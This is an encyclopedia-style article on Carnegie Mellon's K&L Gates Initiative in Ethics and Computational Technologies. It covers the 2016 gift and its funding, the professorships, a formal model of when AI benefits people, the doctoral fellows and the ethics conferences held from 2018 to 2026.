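# Carnegie Mellon's K&amp;L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies

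## The 2016 gift and what it pays for

The K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies is a programme at Carnegie Mellon University, a private research university in Pittsburgh. It supports research, teaching and public discussion on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and other computing. A $10 million gift made in 2016 by K&L Gates, an international law firm also based in Pittsburgh, funds the initiative. The gift created two professorships, whose holders lead the initiative. Alex John London, a philosopher who works on ethics in medicine and AI, holds the senior one, and Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist who studies fairness and accountability in machine learning, holds the junior one.

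The programme's home page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies*, gives its aim as clarifying the ethical and societal issues that arise when people develop or use computing, including fairness and justice, individual autonomy and wellbeing, community empowerment, and accountability. The programme belongs to no single college. London is in the philosophy department of the Dietrich College of Humanities and Social Sciences, while Heidari has posts in two departments of the School of Computer Science. The university's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees* lists doctoral fellows from those two colleges, from engineering, and from Heinz College, the school of public policy. Its *Ethics of AI* page describes the initiative as "CMU-wide" and lists it beside the Block Center for Technology and Society, a related centre with its focus in Heinz College.

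### The announcement

Carnegie Mellon and K&L Gates announced the gift on Wednesday, 2 November 2016, though the university's own copies of the news are dated the day before. In the university's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $10 Million From K&L Gates To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), Subra Suresh, then its president, argued that technology alone would not determine how the century unfolded. Much would depend on how people interacted with it, and on how well its makers foresaw and responded to the unintended consequences of their work. Suresh thought the university was "uniquely positioned" to take up the ethical questions because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had helped to found the field of AI there in the 1950s.

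Peter Kalis, the firm's chairman and global managing partner, said the task was to "define ethical boundaries" around AI as it emerged. He told the New York Times that the firm gave the money to Carnegie Mellon because many disciplines meet there and no single discipline could settle the limits.

Neither of them said much about which questions the money should help researchers answer, but local reporters gave specific examples. A Pittsburgh Post-Gazette story, which ran in Government Technology as *Carnegie Mellon to Study Ethical Issues in Smart Tech, Robotics*, listed liability for driverless-car crashes, smart weapons, jobs lost to robots, and computer monitoring of email and phone calls. Aupperlee's *K&L Gates gives $10M to CMU to study ethics of AI* began with a Carnegie Mellon student whose program for playing the video game Doom had led people to accuse him of building a killer robot.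 David Danks, a philosopher at the university, told Aupperlee that killer robots were "only one instance" of many questions.

National politics and a sensitive local issue both partly explain the gift's timing. Markoff (2016), reporting for the New York Times, placed the gift among a series of efforts to understand and manage AI. The White House had held workshops around the country that year and published a report on AI's possible consequences in October. In September, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had formed a partnership to help establish ethical guidelines for AI. President Obama had also just spoken in Pittsburgh at the White House Frontiers Conference, which Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh hosted. Suresh told the Post-Gazette that this visit, Obama's third to the university while in office, "caught the attention of everyone".

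Uber's hiring was a sore point for Carnegie Mellon. Markoff reported that 36 technical staff and four faculty members had left the university in 2015 for the self-driving car laboratory the company was setting up in Pittsburgh. University officials said they had replaced the departing faculty and hired 13 more professors since. Suresh thought the technology was "far ahead of society's ability to restrain it", but he also thought some people oversold it, and he did not expect self-driving cars to be in widespread use within three years.

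### The terms, item by item

The joint press release, Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), gives the fullest public account of the terms. The gift created the K&L Gates Endowment for Ethics and Computational Technologies "and other endowed funds", and "most of the gift", though not all of it, was for work on ethics and computing. The terms twice mention an endowed chair, which is a professorship funded partly or wholly by the income from a permanent fund.

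| Item | What the firm and the university announced | Tie to ethics or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior chair | An endowed professorship in ethics and computational technologies | Yes |
| Junior chair | A second endowed professorship in the same field, for a junior faculty member | Yes |
| Presidential Fellowships | Support for three doctoral students whose work bears on ethics and computing | Yes |
| Conference | An international meeting every two years for academics and policymakers, meant also to educate the public | Yes |
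| Presidential Scholarship Fund | Financial support for outstanding undergraduates | None |
| K&L Gates Prize | A yearly award to the graduating senior who has best inspired fellow students to love learning | None |

The last two items are ordinary student support under the firm's name. Undergraduates in any subject can receive either, and the student who won the prize in 2023 had majored in biological sciences. Headlines that attributed the whole $10 million to AI ethics therefore somewhat overstated the amount. The exact figure is impossible to work out because the two parties described the split only with the word "most".

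### What $10 million yields in a year

A university invests an endowment gift, aims to keep the principal permanently, and each year spends a portion on the purpose the donor chose. That choice is often legally binding. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom, reported that about 83 percent of Carnegie Mellon's endowment carries spending restrictions.

The trustees set the size of the slice. Pennsylvania law lets them choose a rate between 2 and 7 percent, and in Carnegie Mellon University's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) the approved rate for the fiscal years 2024 and 2025 is 5.0 percent. The university applies that rate to the endowment's average market value over the previous 36 months, so that one good or bad year in the markets does not jolt the budgets that depend on it:

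yearly payout = 5.0% × average value over the past 36 months

For example, a fund that has averaged $10 million over those three years pays out $500,000. If the fund has grown to $10.6 million, that payout is 4.7 percent of its current value. Because of this difference, the university also reports an "effective" rate, the payout divided by the endowment's value at the end of the fiscal year. That rate was 4.7 percent in 2025.

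The actual figure for the K&L Gates money could well be higher by now. Charles Kennedy, the university's chief investment officer, reports in his yearly letter, *Investment Highlights*, an average net return of 9.1 percent a year for the decade to June 2025. The university's payout policy has not changed since 2004. If the firm had paid the full $10 million at once, and the fund had earned 9.1 percent and paid out 4.5 percent of its value each year, it would hold about $15 million after nine years and pay out roughly $675,000 a year. But the firm may have paid in installments, since Carnegie Mellon lets donors spread a pledge over up to five years, and the schedule for this gift is not public.

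Half a million dollars a year, or somewhat more, has to cover six items. A fund of $100,000, about 1 percent of the gift, can supply the $5,000 prize at a 5 percent payout. The chairs require much larger sums. *Carnegie Mellon Endowment*, a 2020 leaflet for the university's donors, lists $1 million as the minimum gift for a professorship. At the leaflet's more cautious payout of about $4,200 a year for every $100,000, a chair of that size brings in $42,000 a year, which would cover only part of a professor's salary. The firm may have put far more than the minimum behind each of its two chairs. Because the split of the gift isn't public, outsiders can't tell how much of London's or Heidari's work it pays for, beyond giving them a title.

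### From "research center" to initiative

The first of the programme's three descriptions came from the press. Markoff wrote that Carnegie Mellon would create a "research center", and other outlets repeated the phrase, including the ABA Journal in *Research center on ethics of artificial intelligence is created with $10M grant*. The joint release does not mention a centre. The university set up a group of endowed funds, which are sums of money with conditions attached. A research centre would usually have its own director and staff.

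For years the university also used the fund's name for the programme. Simmons and Mattera (2018), in *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, credited the Endowment with sponsoring the first conference. Carnegie Mellon University's *Events & Community Engagement*, a page on the programme's own site, lists the Endowment as the host of a series of online public talks in 2020 and 2021. The firm was still using the name "Endowment" in June 2023.

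The word "initiative" became part of the name gradually. Kalis used it in passing in 2016 ("With this initiative, we honor..."). In November 2023, when Carnegie Mellon University celebrated the appointments of London and Heidari, it wrote of "the CMU initiative" in lower case. The capitalised "K&L Gates Initiative" was in use by March 2025, in the university's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates-CMU Conference* (2025). The name therefore probably changed between November 2023 and March 2025, under the present leaders, though an undated web page could have used the new name earlier. The old name may not have lapsed, because Carnegie Mellon's naming rules allow a fund to have one name in the accounts and the thing it supports to have another in public.

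### A law firm paying for ethics research

K&L Gates had given Carnegie Mellon legal advice for decades, and its chairman emeritus, Charles Queenan, had once chaired the university's board of trustees. On 17 February 2016, the same year as the gift, the semiconductor maker Marvell (2016) announced that it would pay Carnegie Mellon $750 million to settle a patent lawsuit that K&L Gates had fought for the university since 2009. The firm had taken the case for a share of the winnings, and its share was $210 million. According to the American Lawyer, which Above the Law's *Good News Out Of The K&L Gates* (2016) quoted, that was only $55 million less than the firm's net income for 2015. Carnegie Mellon expected to keep about $250 million after legal costs and the inventors' share.

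K&L Gates gave its client Carnegie Mellon $10 million less than nine months after earning $210 million from the university's case. The gift was just under 5 percent of the fee. Rubino (2016), in *One Biglaw Firm Wants To Be Ready For Our New Robot Overlords*, cited both sums and called the relationship "symbiotic". Neither party mentioned the lawsuit when it announced the gift, and there is no public evidence that the fee funded it. Given the timing, a simple possible explanation is that the firm was thanking the client responsible for an unusually good year.

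The firm got a lot in return. It says this was the largest gift any law firm had made to a college or university. The gift came in a year when the legal press had mostly been writing about partners leaving; the ABA Journal's *Why are so many K&L Gates partners leaving?* reported 30 departures in two weeks. The firm's name is on two professorships, a fellowship, a scholarship, a prize and a conference. The firm also advises companies in every major industry, and a reputation in AI ethics is useful when those companies need advice on AI.

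The firm's visible role in the programme is in the conferences. K&L Gates (2023) says it works with the university to host them, with support from its internal AI Working Group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Schedule of Events* (2023) lists David Lehman, a partner at the firm, as opening that year's meeting, and one of the firm's government affairs counsellors, a former congressman, as a member of the panel about governing AI. Carnegie Mellon's general counsel explained in the Pittsburgh Business Times' *A Winning Strategy* (2016) that Lehman had overseen the firm's whole relationship with the university for more than a decade, so the donor and client relationships both run at least partly through him.

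Carnegie Mellon University's *Gift Acceptance, Counting and Reporting Policy* (2016) allows a donor to restrict a gift to a purpose, but not to choose who holds a professorship, fellowship or scholarship. Under the same policy, the university turns down gifts that compromise academic freedom. Under the university's *Naming Gifts* (2016), naming a fund gives the donor no say over research outcomes, and officials may consider conflicts of interest before approving a company's name. The university's president approved both policies in August 2016, eleven weeks before the gift's announcement. The university has since amended both, so the current wording may differ from what applied to this gift.

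These rules are sensible, but they have a weakness in who applies them. The vice president in charge of fundraising makes the final decision on a doubtful gift and may consult the president or a review committee. That committee must include the university's general counsel, whose office is also a client of the firm. There is no public record of whether anyone referred the K&L Gates gift to the committee, and the university does not appear to have published the gift agreement, which would contain any special terms.

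Outright criticism of the gift is scarce. One clear example, The Sociable's *Lawyers 'give' Carnegie Mellon $10M for Artificial Intelligence ethics research* (2016), appeared the day after the announcement. The technology site put "gift" in quotation marks, suggested that the firm expected to influence policy through the conference, and asked whether it hoped to become the legal authority on AI. The question about motive is fair, and the firm did little to answer it, making nobody available when the Post-Gazette asked for comment. The Sociable also charged that the firm wanted private discussions whose results would reach the public only once they were already policy. That charge has not held up, because the university has posted recordings of the conference sessions online.

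The broader worry about company money in AI ethics is that researchers will learn to avoid certain subjects, more than that funders will interfere with findings. An endowment is usually considered the form of funding least open to this problem, because the donor hands over the capital and has no yearly renewal to withhold. That argument is fairly strong here, especially since K&L Gates does not build AI systems itself, although some of its clients may. But the firm keeps some influence after the gift because it is also the university's lawyer and could give again.

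## The professors, doctoral fellows and prize winners

In April 2018, seventeen months after announcing the gift, Carnegie Mellon named Illah Nourbakhsh, a professor of robotics, to the senior chair and Molly Wright Steenson, an associate professor of design, to the junior one (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). Nourbakhsh had taught at the university since 1997 and ran its CREATE Lab, which develops robots and other technology for education and local communities. By 2018 the lab's programmes had reached more than 40,000 people. Steenson was a designer and architectural historian whose book *Architectural Intelligence* (2017) traced AI's influence on design and architecture.

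Both chairs had new holders by 1 November 2023, when Carnegie Mellon University held a ceremony for London and Heidari. London had been at the university since 2000 and is best known for work on research ethics, the rules for experiments on human beings. London has helped to shape those rules for more than a decade and sits on the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI. Heidari studies the effects of using machine learning to inform decisions with serious social consequences, and has won best-paper awards at conferences on fairness and on trustworthy machine learning. In its account of the ceremony, the university does not mention Nourbakhsh or Steenson, or explain why the holders changed.

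The chairs passed from people who make things, or study how others make them, to people who work on principles and tests. This benefits a programme about ethics, since the senior professor is now an ethicist by training. The drawback is that neither chair now belongs to a department of robotics or design, where the first holders worked directly on technology that people use. London and Heidari's joint research tries to close some of the gap between ethics and engineering by giving engineers a precise account of what it means to help someone.

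### When does an AI system benefit a person?

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) starts from the finding that roughly half of the many published guidelines for ethical AI do not mention benefit. Companies, meanwhile, sell their products as "assistants". "How many people bought an Alexa and don't use it anymore?" London asked in an interview with Carnegie Mellon University. London and Heidari posted the paper online in August 2023 and published the journal version in *Minds and Machines* in 2024. They credit the US National Science Foundation and the consulting firm PwC in the acknowledgements. As far as the acknowledgements show, other funders paid for this work by the initiative's professors.

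*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) builds on the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. The approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. The paper uses the standard example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat.

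London and Heidari turn this idea into a small mathematical model. What a person can do depends on their resources, x, which include money, information and any AI system they can get hold of. It also depends on personal characteristics, c, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and on social conditions, s, such as public transport and local customs. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs and becomes less safe as those legs weaken, though the house itself stays the same. If f is one way of using the resources, the person ends up with a bundle of activities and states, b:

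b = f(x; s, c)

Three sets of these bundles matter, and it is easiest to think of each bundle as a possible life.

- **Q** contains every life the person could have by choosing differently among their resources and ways of using them.
- **Q\*** contains the lives in Q that keep the person at or above a minimum level of every basic capability. Nussbaum's list has ten, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, and play.
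- **M** contains the lives in Q that are best by the person's own values. Each life gets a separate score, v(b), on each of the person's goals. One life beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on one, and M holds the lives that nothing beats.

London and Heidari keep the scores separate so that their model can work for people who think some parts of life can't be traded for any amount of another, including some followers of Kant. Economists and AI researchers often reduce well-being to a single number, which implies that such trades are always possible.

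They then set two tests that any interaction with an AI system must pass to be morally permissible. The tests apply to everyone the system affects, including a job applicant who never learns that software filtered out their application. A prime mark (′) denotes a set after the interaction.

Minimum test: Q\*′ is not empty.

Life-plan test: for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every goal.

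The system must leave the person at least one way to live above the basic minimum. For each of the person's best possible lives, it must also leave open either that life or one at least as good. An interaction must pass both tests to be permissible, though passing them is not sufficient.

A smart speaker that plays music without the owner reaching for a phone adds an option, but London and Heidari call this a weak benefit because it may matter little to the owner's life. A meaningful benefit either improves someone's access to the basic capabilities, as when AI helps rescuers find people in collapsed buildings, or advances their life plan. To advance a life plan, a system must pass the life-plan test and also make possible a life better than at least one of the best lives previously open to the person.

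### A monitor in the home

The paper's recurring example is an older woman whose adult child installs a device that monitors her at home and reports back. Suppose she has two goals, time with her family and privacy, with invented scores out of 10.

| Life open to her | Family | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home, with weekly family visits | 6 | 9 |
| Move in with her son | 9 | 4 |
| Stay at home and rarely see the family | 2 | 9 |

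Staying at home with visits and moving in with her son are both in M, because each is better than the other on one goal. Rarely seeing the family is not in M, because weekly visits would give her more company and just as much privacy.

Now her son installs the monitor, and her privacy at home falls from 9 to 3. If she is still above the minimum on every basic capability, the monitor passes the minimum test. But it fails the life-plan test, because no life now open to her scores at least 6 for family and 9 for privacy. Moving in with her son is now also better than staying at home on both goals, so the monitor has biased her choice towards moving. The monitor would still fail if safety were added as a third goal, because the test does not let a gain on one goal make up for a loss on another. A monitor that she could freely switch off would pass, because her old life would still be available.

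London and Heidari also describe a system that plans meals, keeps track of groceries and guides a person with early cognitive decline through cooking. If it let her have her family over for dinner more often, staying at home might score 8 for family and still 9 for privacy. That would be better than her old life at home and wouldn't affect the option of moving in, so the system would provide a meaningful benefit.

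The monitor can involve several wrongs, depending on what the people behind it want and how they get their way. London and Heidari use it to illustrate paternalism, coercion and deception. The table extends the example to exploitation and domination.

| Wrong | What defines it | In the monitored home |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Acting for someone's good while overriding their own view of it, without sufficient excuse | The son puts her safety above the privacy she values more |
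| Coercion | Getting one's way by force or threat, with no right to do so | He will stop helping her if she refuses the device |
| Deception | Getting one's way by controlling what someone knows | He hides how much the device records |
| Exploitation | Using someone for another party's material gain | The manufacturer profits from her recordings and gives her no fair return |
| Domination | Having the power to make someone serve one's goals, whatever their own are | He decides how she lives, for whatever reason suits him |

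Coercion and deception are methods that both a well-meaning relative and a fraudster can use. Paternalism and exploitation differ in who is supposed to gain. Domination is the general case, and London and Heidari call it the opposite of assistance. Deception fits the model because information is one of the resources in x. If her son hides an option from her, he puts it out of her reach, just as he would by taking away the money for it.

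Exploitation fits less well, because a person can accept an unfair deal freely and with full knowledge, and gain from it. London and Heidari reply that unfair treatment fails the minimum test because it pushes the person below the minimum for affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal. But someone has to decide what counts as fair before applying the test, so the mathematics adds little here.

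Paternalism is sometimes justified. In the paper's example, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong underground train and his friend drags him off it. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man has not noticed his mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is minor compared with a journey on the wrong train. London and Heidari think AI systems will rarely meet all four conditions. They find paternalism by AI more plausible when people set the limits themselves in advance, as when an older person installs software to cut off scam calls.

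### How usable is the account?

The main difficulty is finding out what a person values. London and Heidari's life-plan test counts only considered values, not passing preferences. Companies can easily record clicks and purchases, but these may reflect little more than momentary impulses. For mass-market products, London and Heidari suggest using the common or average life plans of the intended users. This fits poorly with a theory that starts from the premise that people disagree about the good life. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and do not intend developers to automate the tests.

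Ratti and Graves raise a similar objection to their own capability approach. Principles such as autonomy are hard to apply to software, and capabilities might be just as hard to apply, with "a much heavier theoretical background". They respond by asking what users must already have in order to benefit. They point to a widely used American health algorithm that treated past spending on care as a sign of medical need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending reflects need only among people who can get care. Developers can investigate such assumptions without knowing anyone's life plan. This makes the c and s in London and Heidari's model more practical to study but does not help much with v.

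Scarcity causes a different problem. Suppose an AI system must give the last flat in a sheltered housing block to one of two applicants, and each needs it for the best life open to them. Whoever misses out loses that life and gets nothing as good in return, so the system fails the life-plan test however fairly it chose. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model does not rank the claims of different people, and they leave that to a theory of justice. Until someone supplies one, the tests are much better suited to a personal assistant than to software that allocates jobs, loans or hospital beds.

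Direct take-up of the paper looks modest so far. Ratti and Graves cite it in a footnote as an attempt to formalise ethical concerns, with aims different from their own. The question has become more pressing as people take personal problems to chatbots. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode designed for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly for AI that supports human flourishing, but warns that this could become paternalistic unless users define flourishing for themselves. Both papers share London and Heidari's concern that a system may be overconfident about what is good for its user.

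### The doctoral fellows

Doctoral students must be nominated for a Presidential Fellowship through the dean of their college. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship Recipients Announced* (2025), the programme supports up to three students a year. A faculty committee led by London and Heidari judges the quality and likely impact of the research, its engagement with ethical problems, its use of several disciplines, and the student's record and support from advisers. The university's 2023 and 2025 announcements do not specify how much a fellow receives.

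| Academic year | Fellows and their fields |
|---|---|
| Before 2023–24 | María Alejandra Arciniegas Gómez (philosophy), Christina Boyce-Jacino (social and decision sciences), Amanda Coston (machine learning and public policy), Sanghamitra Dutta (electrical and computer engineering), Maggie Oates (societal computing), Joseph Seering (human-computer interaction), Qinlan Shen (language technologies), Helen Zeng (information systems and management) |
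| 2023–24 | Lingwei Cheng (public policy), Anna Kawakami (human-computer interaction), Sara Mahdizadeh Shahri (electrical and computer engineering), Zeyu Tang (philosophy) |
| 2023–24 or 2024–25 | Chan Young Park (language technologies), Mateo Dulce Rubio (statistics and public policy), Lindsay Graff (civil and environmental engineering) |
| 2024–25 | Tzu-Sheng Kuo and Wesley Hanwen Deng (human-computer interaction), Veronica Muriga (electrical and computer engineering) |
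| 2025–26 | Akhila Yerukola (computer science), Cheyu Lin (civil and environmental engineering), Sofia Rodriguez-Chaves (business) |

Carnegie Mellon University's records of the fellows are inconsistent and incomplete. *2023-2024 K&L Gates Presidential Fellows* lists Park, Dulce Rubio and Graff for that year, while the programme's team page lists them for the following year. *New K&L Gates Presidential Fellows To Further Research on Responsible AI* gives a total of eleven fellows by June 2023, but *K&L Gates Presidential Fellows Bios* includes twelve. The biographies do not date the early awards, so the 2018 and 2019 cohorts are hard to reconstruct. Lev (2020), in *CMU Names K&L Gates Presidential Fellows*, reported three new fellows for 2020, one each from computer science, Dietrich and Heinz.

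Carnegie Mellon University's *Latest News*, which lists the programme's announcements, has none for 2026–27. The university may still make one, since it did not name Kuo, Deng and Muriga until January 2025, well into their fellowship year.

Of the 21 people in the table, nine, counting Coston, studied in computer science and five in engineering. Only Arciniegas Gómez and Tang were in philosophy, London's department. The fellowship therefore mostly pays for technical and social research by people who build or study computing systems, which restores some of the connection to this work that the chairs lost when they left robotics and design.

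Kuo's aims are similar to Nourbakhsh's. Kuo builds tools and procedures that let the communities an AI system affects take part in its design, evaluation and governance, whereas developers usually decide centrally how a system should behave and how to judge it. This research has won awards at two leading conferences on human-computer interaction. Deng studies how to find flaws in AI systems before they do harm. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *2024-2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellows*, Deng plans to use the fellowship to develop and evaluate WeAudit, an online platform where members of the public help to audit and red-team generative AI. The university seldom ties fellowship money to a particular project in this way.

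Dutta worked on how to measure bias when part of a disparity may be legally defensible. Under American employment law, an employer can sometimes defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the business needs it. If a company's software recommends higher salaries for men than for women, for example, some of the gap may reflect seniority, which the employer can defend. Dutta's measure isolates the part that seniority and other such "critical" features cannot explain. It uses partial information decomposition, a technique that separates what each of several variables reveals on its own from what they reveal jointly. Someone must still choose the critical features. If women lack seniority because the company once refused to promote them, treating seniority as critical would excuse the effects of that earlier discrimination.

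Tang uses causal analysis to study fairness and the social effects of AI. A lender's software, for example, might turn down more applicants from one neighbourhood than from another. Statistics can show the gap, but a causal model is needed to work out how much of it comes from the address itself and how much from other factors, such as lower incomes, and so what a change to the software would achieve.

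Other fellows interpret ethics research more broadly. Muriga designs emergency communication systems that use signals from existing satellites to serve rural areas with poor phone coverage. Rodriguez-Chaves, the first fellow from the business school, studies whether employees who are more alert to moral questions want to keep more human oversight of AI at work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Three Carnegie Mellon Students Named the 2025-2026 K&L Gates Initiative Presidential Fellows* (2025). Lin uses sensors to infer people's mental states from their body movements while protecting their privacy. An employer who used this technology without the same care for privacy could cause the sort of harm the programme is meant to address.

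It is hard to tell how much of this research the initiative made possible. Seering's biography is unusually clear in describing the fellowship as the main funding for research on online communities and their moderation. Coston also held fellowships from Meta and the National Science Foundation, and Shen had one from the foundation too. These strong students would probably have found support elsewhere, so the fellowship may have mattered more for steering them towards ethical questions, or bringing them together, than for keeping them in research.

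Kuo and Deng were both students of Ken Holstein, who sat on the committee that chose them. Universities often ask committee members to stand aside when their own students are candidates. Holstein may well have done so, but the announcement does not mention any such rule.

### The K&L Gates Prize

The $5,000 prize is for seniors who inspire fellow students to love learning, and has little to do with ethics or computational technologies. The university looks for intellect, academic achievement, engagement with others and character. It announced on 19 May that Kel-Li Chen had won the 2026 prize. Zoe Schneider won in 2025 and Claire Chiang, the biologist, in 2023. *Academics and the Student Experience* records that Jacob Feldgoise, an earlier winner, studied policy and management along with science and technology policy, and left for a junior fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment for International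 Peace.

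## The conferences on ethics and AI, 2018 to 2026

K&L Gates promised a "biennial international conference" in *Firm, Carnegie Mellon University Create $10 Million Endowment to Study Ethical Issues*. The plan soon expanded, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU To Host Conference on Ethics and AI* (2018), the meetings would alternate between Pittsburgh and "other global cities". The initiative has held four conferences so far, all on the Pittsburgh campus.

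| Date | Subject | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 April 2018 | Equity, trust, regulation and empowerment | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research |
| 21–22 June 2023 | Responsible AI systems, generative AI, community views and health equity | Manuela Veloso, JPMorgan Chase |
| 10–11 March 2025 | Ethics and governance of generative AI | DJ Patil, GreatPoint Ventures; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft |
| 5 November 2026 | AI in medicine | John Halamka, Mayo Clinic Platform |

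K&L Gates promised a conference every two years. From 2018, that schedule would have produced five by now, two of them outside Pittsburgh. Only four have been held, because five years passed between the first and the second. Since 2023 the gaps between conferences have been about 21 and 20 months, slightly shorter than promised.

### The first conference

David Danks and Illah Nourbakhsh chaired the 2018 conference. Danks thought people often develop and deploy AI and robots without enough public discussion of the effects, and he wanted experts from different fields to consider those effects together.

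Carnegie Mellon University's schedule set out a separate problem for each session. The equity session distinguished access to a technology from its impact, since two people who can both use it may fare very differently. The trust panel discussed systems that people find hard to understand, and the policy panel discussed AI and robots that fall outside existing regulation. The empowerment session started from the premise that computing can give people more control over their lives but also take away their jobs. The panellists included reporters from the New York Times and WIRED, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and Kerstin Vignard of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

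Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research labs, gave the main lecture. Simmons and Mattera reported that he saw an "ethical imperative" to use AI to save and improve lives. He borrowed Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", meaning choosing an option that is good enough when nobody can find the best one. By that reasoning, waiting for a perfect medical system could mean losing some patients whom an imperfect one might have saved.

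Chatham University's *Dr. Stephanie Rosenthal Takes BE Students to Exclusive Tech Conference* (2018), written by a business student in the audience, gives a longer account of the lecture. Horvitz had started out in medicine, where he saw many deaths from medical error and hospitals that kept their data in separate stores. He wanted AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and he called for better technical knowledge among federal policymakers and the public.

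Horvitz also described wondering whether his Tesla, which could recognise people and animals, would recognise the orange barrels on a highway. He headed for them with the automatic steering on, came too close, and took back the wheel. The student concluded that users still supply half of the intelligence in such systems. It is also worrying that even a leading AI researcher couldn't tell what the car would recognise without driving at it, and that most owners would never think to check.

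The first four Presidential Fellows also gave talks, though none appears in the programme's published biographies of fellows. Veronica Marotta studied privacy and the collection of consumer data, Allanté Whitmore studied automated vehicles, and Zachary Wojtowicz studied when computing helps, replaces or undermines human thought. Abigail Marsh studied the monitoring of teenagers for their safety at an age when they need privacy. London and Heidari later examined much the same conflict, with the generations reversed, in their example of the older woman and her son.

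### Five years without a conference

Under the two-year plan, the next conference was due in 2020, and Stephanie Rosenthal, who took the Chatham students to the first one, was looking forward to it. But Carnegie Mellon University lists no conference between 2018 and 2023 and does not explain the gap. There is no public sign that a date or host city was ever chosen. The COVID-19 pandemic is the most likely reason, especially as it was another city's turn to host and international travel had largely stopped. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a conference in 2022, when many academic conferences were meeting in person again.

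The initiative ran smaller public events instead. The university dates the online series to 2020 and 2021, but the four events with known dates all took place in the second half of 2021. According to Carnegie Mellon, Nourbakhsh opened the first of them on 27 July on the video-streaming site Twitch. Beatrix Livesey-Stephens, a linguistics student from the University of Aberdeen, played *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 video game about a society with humanlike androids, while Abhijat Biswas, a robotics doctoral student, commented on the ethical questions as they came up.

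The other three were more conventional:

- On 3 November a computer musician, an architect and a scholar of writing discussed AI and creativity with City of Asylum, a Pittsburgh organisation that shelters endangered writers.
- On 6 November Robert Kraut drew on 25 years of research in a talk about online life and mental health, which the initiative arranged with CompFest, a student-run computing conference in Indonesia.
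- On 1 December the initiative was a partner in a university summit on careers in responsible technology. The non-profit All Tech Is Human ran the event.

In 2022 Nourbakhsh and Adya Danaditya taught Ethics and Robotics, a course that extended the initiative's work to Pittsburgh's neighbourhoods. Eleven students did their final projects with local organisations, according to Carnegie Mellon University. One group made videos and infographics with Casa San Jose to warn Latino and other immigrants about online scams. Another planned a panel on AI and white-collar jobs with the local community college, and a third worked with City of Asylum on an event about AI and art.

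These projects were coursework, so the initiative may have contributed little to them beyond Nourbakhsh's chair. They did fit one of the gift's stated purposes, educating the public, and the scam warnings were for people unlikely to attend a conference on campus. The university does not appear to have published figures on how many people the projects reached.

### Local voices in 2023

The second conference kept some of this emphasis on neighbourhoods. Nourbakhsh chaired it with Rayid Ghani, who works on machine learning and public policy, and joined London and Heidari for an opening session on the conference's past and future. Michael Skirpan, a computer ethicist who had spoken in 2018, led local community leaders in a discussion of what they wanted and feared from AI. Carnegie Mellon asked them to consider where it could most benefit marginalised communities.

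The panel on responsible AI considered which regulations and certificates should govern the design and use of AI. It included Reva Schwartz, who led work on bias in AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk. Generative AI had its own session, seven months after ChatGPT came out. Its speakers were an artist, a teacher of writing, a roboticist and the head of a community organisation. This suited a discussion of effects on artists and writers, but nobody was there from the companies that made the systems to answer for them.

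Veloso gave the main lecture and then talked with the university's president, Farnam Jahanian. She had been on the trust panel in 2018 as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates Distinguished Lecture in Ethics and Computational Technologies*, she left three months later to set up AI research at JPMorgan Chase, where her team's aims included fighting financial crime and sharing data safely.

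The health equity panel discussed whether computing could reduce unequal access to care. The Jewish Healthcare Foundation's *Karen Wolk Feinstein Moderates Panel at CMU-K&L Gates Conference* lists topics including "digital twins", computer models that mirror a real patient or organ, and closer research ties between Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. All three panellists worked at the University of Pittsburgh or an affiliated institute. With so many local speakers, the meeting was useful to the city but hardly the international conference the firm had promised.

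### Generative AI in 2025

The third conference drew more speakers from outside Pittsburgh, and reporters covered its disagreements. Heidari opened it with a list of headlines about harm. The top headline was about a man who had died by suicide after bonding with a chatbot.

Patil, the first keynote speaker, had been the US government's first chief data scientist, under President Obama. He spoke while Elon Musk was cutting the federal workforce, and won applause for demanding "absolutely zero tolerance for cruelty" in any change of government. Patil argued that civil servants have the expertise to get things done. He also warned that legislators might pass AI rules without funding the staff to carry them out.

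His example of a hard problem was medical privacy. One cancer patient found a supportive community by sharing her diagnosis on Facebook, while another person had private information exposed there without consent. A strict rule could protect the second person but cut the patient off from help.

Michael Feffer, a doctoral student in the audience, liked Patil's perspective but wanted more substance. Robinson-Johnson, in *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI*, found this ironic because Patil had himself complained of talk without action. Feffer's criticism seems fair, since in the reported remarks Patil explained well why the problems are difficult but did not propose a privacy rule or a way to fund enforcement.

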